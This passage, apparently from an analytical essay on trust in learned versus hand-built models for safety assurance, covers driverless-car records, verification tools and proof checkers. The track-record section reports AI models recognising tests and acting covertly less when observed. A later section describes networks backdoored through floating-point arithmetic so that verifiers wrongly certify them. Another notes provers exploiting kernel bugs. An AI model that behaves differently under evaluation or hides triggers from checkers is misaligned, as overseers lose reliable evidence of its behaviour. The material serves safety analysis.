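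The calculation also depends on how errors at different steps are related. Suppose a route of 10,000 steps contains exactly one patch of ice, at an unknown step, that the model doesn't allow for. The chance that the model is wrong at any given step is one in 10,000. The formula would give a 37 per cent chance that the model is right throughout, but the real chance is zero, since the car is certain to reach the ice. The formula fails because each step without ice makes ice at the next one slightly more likely. If ε limits only the chance of error at each step considered separately, the chance that the model is right throughout is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − nε, which here is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues offer their formula as a very simple example, and it is correct if ε still limits the chance of error at the next step after any run of steps without one.

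Errors can also be related in a way that makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a processor model has left out a limit and is wrong at every step, and that otherwise it is right at every step. The chance that it is right throughout is then 99 per cent, however long the program runs. With ε = 0.01, the formula would give about 37 per cent after a hundred steps. Omissions in hand-built models are often like this. They don't accumulate with time, but every machine that relies on the model has the same fault, so many cars could fail at once in the first freezing weather.

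Finding a credible value for ε is the hardest part. Engineers can estimate it for a learned model from past errors, but the estimate covers only conditions like those in the data. For a hand-built model, ε is the chance that its builders overlooked something, and they have no obvious way to count what they overlooked. None of the software studies provides a number that an engineer could use for a street or a hospital.

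### Nature and designed systems

These studies don't show that either kind of model is sounder in general. Hand-built models did best where people had designed the thing being modelled. Researchers looked hard for errors in the verified parts of CompCert and the three distributed systems and found essentially none. The learned taxi network also worked in a small, fully specified world, but it made illegal moves on long rides despite having an almost perfect internal map. The case for hand-built models is therefore strong for processors and protocols.

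The weather studies favour learned models. Specialists spent decades developing the physics-based ensemble, but it missed more heat records than the AI ensembles did, even when weather-station readings were used as the true temperatures. Someone who thinks the bitter lesson applies to assurance artifacts can fairly cite this as a case where learning improved on hand-built physics even in rare conditions, where critics expected it to fail. The result matters to anyone who judges soundness first by truth to the world.

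But better forecasts aren't yet sound ones. Between a tenth and a sixth of heat records were above WeatherNext 2's whole range by the most favourable measure, and about half were by the station data. An upper limit that fails that often on extreme days would be useless in a safety proof. So would one from the physics-based ensemble, because both systems were designed to predict the weather rather than to set limits on it. A sound model of summer heat would be more like a guarantee that London can't exceed some very high temperature in the next three days. It would be a poor forecast, but a hospital could use it to choose a cooling system.

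None of these studies tested a hand-built model of a complicated natural setting against a learned model when both were claimed to be sound, which is the comparison that would matter most for premise 2. Such a test would have to measure how wide each model's limits were as well as how often they failed, since a model that allowed any temperature would never fail.

The studies also leave out people and deliberate attempts to exploit a model. The taxi network learned from random walks, not from drivers with reasons for choosing a route. Csmith generates its programs at random, and the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. A capable AI system searching for the cheapest design that passes a check would expose gaps much more effectively than random programs or the weather, so a model that passed these tests might still fail when such a system relied on it.

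## Whether a track record can justify trust without inspection

A city that licenses driverless taxis can count their crashes without inspecting the neural networks that steer them. If a long enough record justifies trust, learned models can be trusted for their measured performance, which is also how they got their scores, and nobody has to write or audit a world model. People who think the bitter lesson covers assurance artifacts rely heavily on this possibility, because a learned model's accuracy doesn't show that it leaves nothing out.

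### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should prefer a diagnostic system with demonstrated accuracy to a less accurate one that people can explain. His opponents expect a medical expert to resemble a structural engineer, who can explain why a bridge will bear a given load. London replies that engineers can do this because they know nearly all the relevant causes, whereas medical researchers usually don't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.

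Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. In both cases, a count of outcomes was better evidence than a plausible account of causes. London warns that a blanket preference for simpler models can be lethal.

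He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it. He also wants trials against standard care before hospitals adopt a system, and audits afterwards.

One of London's own examples suggests the best objection. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than average. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have put them in danger. A longer record of correct predictions wouldn't have exposed the problem, since every prediction came from a setting where asthmatics already got the extra care. The researchers chose a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

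London thinks the network was right about the question it was trained on, and that the hospital should use it for nothing else. This is fair, but somebody first has to notice that the hospital's question is a different one, and they notice because they know something about asthma. A trial of the ranking in actual use would also have revealed the difference, though patients might have died as a result.

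*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. London's argument works best when failures are common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate while they are counted, but people who want safety proofs are usually worried about rare, severe failures.

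### Trust in the process

Philosophers of science met a similar problem with computer simulations. A simulated epidemic may involve more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so nobody can justify the result by going through them. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose computational reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso gives you much more reason to expect another tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one made it by luck.

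A track record of successes and failures is only one of four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek list. They put more weight on verification and validation, in which engineers check that a program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. Another source is agreement between models built in different ways. For example, one simulation of an epidemic in Italy followed individual people, and another followed whole populations linked by travel. The two gave very similar times for the peak of infections, although 5 to 10 per cent more people caught the disease in the second. The last source is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself.

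In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored about 95 per cent, and the score held up when they changed the network's design. Durán thinks they still had no justification for believing its verdicts, because we know that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, not on the shape of a face.

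Under computational reliabilism, a test that gives us reason to trust a simulation must itself be reliable, and so must whatever supports the test. Durán and Formanek require this chain of support but admit they can't say where it ends. In practice, it usually ends with people examining something, such as the data, the test procedure or the code. People therefore inspect the process that produced the model rather than the model itself. The theory also supports relying on a proof checker, since engineers can examine the checker, a small program, even if they can't read the million-line proof it accepted.

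Other philosophers doubt that reliability is enough. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model can still fail to give its users knowledge, and connects this to models that break down when conditions change. Suppose a network recognises tumours partly by the label that a cancer hospital prints on its scans. It could be right for years and then fail when the hospital changes the label. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with a model. Under reliabilism, the doctor should defer if the model is more reliable, but the paper concludes that the theory can't currently resolve such disagreements. An average record doesn't show whether the doctor or the model is more reliable for a particular patient.

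### How much a clean record proves

A record of good outcomes also has limits that we can calculate. Suppose a system has completed n independent trials under constant conditions without failing, and its true chance of failure per trial is p. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out, at the 95 per cent level, any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

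(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, we get

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an infusion pump has worked 1,000 times without a fault, the statistical rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most 3 times in 1,000. A hospital that uses the pump 50 times a day could still have about 55 failures a year.

Aviation authorities generally want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine running day and night about 342,000 years, or ten thousand machines about 34 years.

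Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that testing can't establish such low failure rates for software on which lives depend. Installing several separately written programs doesn't solve the problem. Engineers could multiply the programs' failure rates together only if the programs failed independently, and they would need an equally impractical amount of testing to show that independence.

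In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related point about prediction. Suppose we start with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure,

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

Without prior reasons to expect a low failure rate, a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through another year. For a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 more hours, it would need to have run for about 10 million hours without failing. Anyone who claims better odds from the same record needs good prior reasons to expect a low failure rate, and these must come from something other than the test, such as a simple design or a proof.

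Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to driving in 2016, when the American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take twelve and a half years to drive that far, and they would have to drive further if any deaths occurred.

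| Deaths in the record | Largest expected number that the record can't rule out | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's total. The company reports that by the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving on ordinary streets in the same areas.

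| Harm | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | What the mileage supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | A reduction of about 82 per cent |
| Anyone is injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | A reduction of about 82 per cent |
| Anyone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | A reduction of about 95 per cent, based on very few crashes |
| Anyone is killed | No separate figure | No separate figure | No conclusion yet |

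The figures for serious injury imply that Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The table of deaths above applies to any rare event, and a record with three events rules out an expected number above 7.8. Even allowing for luck, that is a reduction of at least 87 per cent. This assumes both counts are accurate, but Waymo may have missed some serious injuries, because it relies on police reports to identify them and lists a crash as unknown if the report doesn't arrive in time.

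The record is less impressive for some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, when 93 were expected, but in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, when 169 were expected. They were in 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, when 13 were expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its total is close to the 275 million needed to show that it matches the national death rate, but that threshold applies only if nobody has died. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, landed in the path of another vehicle and died. The car may not have been at fault, but a count that ignores fault has to include him. With one death, the fleet needs 435 million miles.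 The national rate is also a poor standard for city streets, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

Computation can produce simulated miles but not real ones. When Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, their system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it counts as evidence only if the simulation is faithful to real roads. Relying on it therefore means justifying trust in a world model, which a track record was supposed to make unnecessary.

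Independent researchers have confirmed the general direction of the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Police-reportable crashes were 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Insurance claims are consistent with these findings. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for the general driving population.

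Counting crashes required a lot of judgement. The IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that ordinary people can't reasonably be expected to evaluate a model's reliability themselves. A track record can justify public trust only if someone with the data and the skills has examined it.

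The choice of what to count can also hide a hazard. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, a car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police data on human drivers work the same way. This rule is fair if people and driverless cars cause crashes without contact equally often. But Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious, and a car that stops in the wrong place can cause a crash without being touched.

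The San Francisco and Phoenix figures are still good evidence that the cars injure fewer people there than human drivers do. But Waymo gathered them on public roads, so they couldn't have justified sending out the first driverless car. Waymo describes the record as a check after the fact. The company decides whether a new version is safe enough through a safety case, a type of assurance case, completed before release.

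### When the record stops applying

A record supports a prediction only if the future resembles the past in the ways that matter. Waymo's 271 million miles come from cities that get little or no snow, so they are almost no evidence about driving in a blizzard. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best diagnoses of local doctors. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

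Conditions can change even if the cars stay in the same city. Of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 happened when another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. The record therefore depends on other drivers as well as the software. Dalrymple and colleagues worried that people might start driving more aggressively around driverless cars. In one of the 78 crashes, an SUV driver apparently cut in front of a Waymo car and deliberately backed into it twice.

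Software updates complicate this record because many versions drove the 271 million miles. Waymo pools their data, as researchers commonly do for other safety technologies, because each version has too few miles to analyze separately. Suppose one version drives 15 million miles, about what the fleet covered in a month in late 2025, without a death. By the rule of three, its death rate could still be as high as 20 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the national rate.

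The pooled record is stronger evidence than this if successive versions have much in common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study in which Waymo's cars had 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries over their first 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82 per cent, after years of updates and several new cities. That suggests the company's process for developing and approving software is reliable. Computational reliabilists recommend this kind of evidence, but it wouldn't be much reassurance about a version with a completely new design.

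The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which isn't true of machines that share software. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. In early April, its cars appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, some on freeways, seemingly causing several crashes. For a failure that affects the whole fleet, a day of operation is one trial, however many cars are on the road. A thousand days without such a failure would still be consistent with a rate of about one a year.

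A track record predicts future behavior even less well when there is an adversary, because the failure rate in ordinary use doesn't limit the failure rate under attack. If a system fails on one input in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss the failure, but an attacker who finds it once can repeat it.

An advanced AI system may notice the difference between testing and use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to train models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. In tests of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions rarer. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had voiced suspicion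 that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

A small change to the rule of three shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only (1 − q)n of the tests are informative, and n clean results give an upper bound of

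p ≈ 3 / ((1 − q)n)

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent if the model recognises none of them as tests and 1 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough. Testers don't know what fraction the model recognises, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. They could try to measure recognition by examining the network's internal activity, but then they would no longer be relying on the track record alone.

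### What regulators and developers ask for

Aviation authorities have faced the billion-hour problem for decades. They ordinarily require software developers to follow a stricter process when a failure would be more serious, rather than assign the software a failure probability.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is extending this approach to machine learning. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on proposed guidance for trustworthy AI, which builds on its earlier guidance on "learning assurance". Under learning assurance, a developer must define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that the training data represent them. The developer must also keep test data separate, demonstrate that the model performs well and tolerates disturbances, and verify that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one tested. The system must also give its users suitable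 explanations.

EASA therefore doesn't accept test results alone, but it doesn't expect an inspector to work out what every parameter of a network means either. A model can pass without being a readable description of the world. This position is close to computational reliabilism, with inspectors mostly examining how the developer made and tested the model. A supporter of learned models could reasonably say that it leaves room for scaled learning in aircraft, as long as developers document the process well enough for others to check.

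AI developers are beginning to use similar terms. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how they should work for the most advanced AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come even earlier, before developers train a model at the limit of current abilities (a frontier training run). OpenAI made this proposal as a company that would have to write such arguments rather than as a regulator that would accept them.

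Test results alone couldn't satisfy OpenAI's proposal, because the model to be tested wouldn't exist yet. A developer could cite the records of earlier models, but would have to explain why those records should carry over to a more capable model that may be better at recognising tests. Otherwise the argument would have to depend on safeguards that engineers can inspect before training begins, such as limits on what the model can access during the run.

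## Whether general methods have won inside verification itself

For more than half a century, computer scientists have been building tools that prove things about hardware, software and mathematics. This field produces assurance artifacts, so its history is a more direct test of premise 2 than chess is. Growing computation has changed the field a great deal, but some parts of the work much more than others.

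### Old solvers on new machines

Many verification tools turn a question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. A solver has to find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist.

Suppose railway engineers want to know whether signals A and B can both be green. Signal A can be green only if the points are set to the left, and signal B only if they aren't. To check, the engineers add two more conditions, that A is green and that B is green. No setting of the points meets all four conditions, so the signals can't both be green. This example is small enough to check by hand, but a real station might need thousands of variables, and even 100 true-or-false variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

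In the early 1990s, the main type of solver guessed a value, followed its consequences and went back if it reached a contradiction. Later solvers added clause learning, in which the solver finds the guesses that caused a contradiction and adds a condition that rules out that combination.

Computers also became much faster over this period. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on old and new computers to separate the effect of faster computers from that of better solvers. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

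| Average number of problems solved | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

The three new solvers solved 77, 98 and 106 problems on the old computer, and the three old solvers solved 71, 76 and 93 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting a problem as solved if any of the group's three solvers solved it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

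They also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent successive generations. His basic backtracking solver finished 4 problems on the 2019 computer, while his clause-learning solver finished 31 on the 1999 one. But when another program simplified the problems first, the backtracking solver finished 45 on the 2019 computer.

This result is consistent with the bitter lesson, even though twenty years of faster hardware did no better than twenty years of human ingenuity. Sutton contrasts general methods with knowledge of a domain, and clause learning contains no knowledge of railways. The newer solvers also gained more from the newer computer, solving an average of 97 additional problems compared with 27 for the older ones. Sutton would expect this, because he thinks the methods that win are the ones that can use additional computation. The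 comparison is rough, however, because developers had tuned the newer solvers for modern processors and had often used this same collection of problems for tuning.

People still had to translate the railway into conditions. If the engineers forget that the points can jam halfway, a faster solver will only give them false assurance sooner. The case therefore favours the view that the lesson covers how people make artifacts. Solvers changed enormously, but they still read problems in a format proposed in 1993, and anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the conditions. When no solution exists, modern solvers can also write out a proof of this that a separate program can check.

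### Bounds on a neural network

A neural network's parameters are learned rather than written by hand, but they are still numbers in a known formula. A verification tool can therefore prove properties of a network even if no person understands how the network works.

Suppose a tiny network receives a number x, which is how many metres a car has drifted to the right of its lane's centre (negative if it has drifted left). It calculates the strength y of the steering correction:

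a = max(0, x),  b = max(0, −x),  y = a + b

Here a and b are ReLU neurons, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

Bound propagation computes the range of values in a network one layer at a time. Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because it allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which would require the car to be on both sides of the lane.

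Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every possible x, which completes the proof.

Better tools replace the ranges with straight lines. For every x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, without any split. Lines are rarely this exact in a large network, so tools use them to avoid most splits and split only when necessary. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

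### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, became a standard test for verification tools. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, and explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each, which took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Testers had checked the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of encounters covers every input a network can receive.

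*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver with special rules for ReLU neurons. Given four hours per question, none of the five general-purpose solvers tested answered more than three of eight simple test questions. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. In this case, a method designed around the structure of the problem beat general ones.

Harder properties still took Reluplex a long time to check. One property limits the score that the networks give to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove it for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found another property false for 35 networks, though people later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the specification had been stricter than necessary.

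By 2026, three tools could solve all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or about 94 per cent. It runs on graphics processors and tightens its straight-line bounds by gradient ascent, which is similar to the method developers use to train networks. The main part of the competition grew from 16 sets of problems in 2025 to 24 in 2026 (for the 2025 figure, see Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

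The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winner proved all 18 of the properties set for VGG16. But size isn't a good guide to difficulty, because some of these properties allow only one pixel to change. On a set of 60 harder questions about much less accurate image classifiers, the winner answered 38.

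Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks then make more mistakes. One of the classifiers behind those 60 questions labels 57 per cent of its test images correctly. The winning tool could prove for only 35 per cent of all the test images that the label stays correct when every colour value may shift by up to 8 parts in 255. People who think the bitter lesson reaches assurance artifacts can fairly cite this, because no one can prove much about the networks that perform best.

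People also still choose what to prove. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a pedestrian", so people verifying image networks usually check only whether a slightly altered picture keeps its label. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately call such requirements properties rather than specifications. A network could satisfy such a property for every picture in a test set and still mislabel many of them.

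One set of questions in the 2026 competition used a learned world model, a small network trained to approximate how a quadrotor drone moves. The tools had to prove that a controller would keep this simulated drone stable. Two tools answered all 80 questions. Their proofs apply to a real drone only if somebody can also bound the difference between its movement and the network's approximation.

### A verifier written by an AI system

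The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It answered 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. A general-purpose AI system had helped write a verifier that came close to one built on years of specialist research, although Vibecheck used many techniques that specialists had published.

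This is strong evidence that learning can take over the making of verification tools. But the result also exposes a weakness in the field, which is that a tool doesn't have to supply a proof when it claims that a property is true. The organisers discover a mistake in such a claim only if another tool finds a violation, or if they built the question with a known answer. They can check a claim that a property is false, because the tool has to supply an input that violates the property and they run the network on that input.

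Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked valid evidence. Vibecheck reported 1,947 properties as true with no known errors, which is encouraging. But that record doesn't prove any particular claim, and nobody can confirm one without trusting a large program that an AI system wrote.

Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that other programs could check. It would then matter much less who or what had written the verifier. For now, neural-network verification supports only half of the view that separates finding from checking, because the programs that do the finding have improved enormously but people usually have to trust them.

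### Exact numbers and rounded ones

A correct proof about a network may not apply to the program that runs it. Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each calculation.

The common single-precision format can't represent 16,777,217. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format, it rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The order of a sum can therefore change the answer:

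(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both answers are 1. An attacker could hide the first sum inside a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well if the result is 1 and reverses its decisions if the result is 0. A verifier that reasons about exact numbers would prove the network safe, but the network would reverse its decisions on a computer that adds in this order.

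Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic and use them to trigger hidden behaviour. These networks misled every verifier tested. More careful arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this problem, because the proof still wouldn't be about the network as the computer actually runs it. Knowing which computer will run the network may not be enough either, since a machine that calculates in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order each time.

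Researchers had known about a simpler form of the problem for years. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors didn't guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) later showed how to construct images that exploit such errors.

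As with CompCert's processor model, the proof can be correct while the model omits a limit of the real machine. One remedy is to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems for tools that attempt this, but its largest networks have 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGG16. Another remedy is to run networks in integer arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the numbers stay within range. Both remedies depend on someone noticing that the model should include rounding, and more computing power wouldn't have revealed that omission.

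### From tactics to learned provers

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Writing every step by hand is slow, so since the 1970s people have written tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. A tactic might simplify an equation or split a proof into cases, and it encodes its author's knowledge of how to prove a certain kind of statement.

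Neural networks have since taken over much of this work. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-f found short proofs that users of the proof system Metamath accepted into their library. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had learned by attempting millions of formal problems, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into the formal language Lean.

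Provers are especially well suited to learning. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easily people can verify the results. He favours tasks with objective answers that a computer can check quickly, reliably and in large numbers. Formal proving fits this description well, so developers can reward a prover for every proof that the checker accepts.

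Wei also points out that some claims are much easier to propose than to check. Anyone can suggest a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy could take years. The assumptions in a world model are often like this. If Wei is right, we should expect AI systems to improve faster at finding proofs than at finding true assumptions.

### What OpenAI's proofs left unchecked

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. Most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs, so a computer can check those proofs.

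Only about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. The day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A proof checker would reject an argument that depended on a wrong sign, if somebody had formalised it.

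Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. Suppose a manuscript claims a result for all whole numbers, but the Lean version covers only even ones. The checker would rightly accept the proof, and the claim about odd numbers would remain unproved. A checker also can't establish that a result is new or important.

A checker also doesn't confirm how anyone found a proof. OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model. The proofs Lean has checked don't depend on whether OpenAI's account is accurate, so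 theorem proving is the best case for the view that the lesson covers making artifacts but not accepting them.

### Why the kernel stayed small

As provers became more powerful, the trusted kernel of a proof assistant stayed small and explicit. The design goes back to LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. Only a small core of the program, which applied the basic rules of logic, could mark a statement as a theorem. A tactic could be complicated or even faulty, because the core would not build a theorem from an invalid step.

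Learned provers can use the same arrangement. They would gain very little from a learned kernel, because a kernel's job is to apply fixed rules without exception. Even a network that judged 999 out of 1,000 proofs correctly would be a terrible kernel, since a powerful prover could search for the false proofs it accepts.

Small kernels have had faults too. Users of Coq (now called Rocq) and other proof assistants have found bugs in trusted code that let them prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. These bugs seem to have done little damage, because people proving ordinary theorems rarely run into them.

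Developers who reward a learned prover for every proof the kernel accepts will also reward it for exploiting a bug in the kernel, and a prover that makes millions of attempts is more likely to find one. A second checker, written independently, reduces the danger because a false proof would have to get past both. Some proof assistants can also save time by running compiled code as part of a proof, but then people have to trust the compiler as well, which is usually far larger than the kernel.

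### Who writes the specification

Verified software combines the code that runs, which *AlgoVeri* (2026) calls the implementation, with a specification and a proof that the code meets it.

It is easy to write a specification that is too weak. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of patients by age and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same patients as the input.

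Most benchmarks avoid this problem by supplying the specification. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks and lists only two that require a model to write the specification, the code and the proof. Of the other six, three require the code and the proof, and three require only the proof.

Language models can do well when people have written the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) collected 12,504 specifications and asked ordinary language models to write code with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of problems in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so these figures don't rank the languages fairly. Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably helped. The success rate on the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs had risen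 from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

Specifications are harder to score than code or proofs. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) evaluates all three separately in Lean. It runs the code on test cases and uses Lean to check the proofs. For a specification, it first tries to prove that it accepts exactly the same results as a human-written one. These attempts succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time, whereas tests accepted more than 40 per cent of the specifications.

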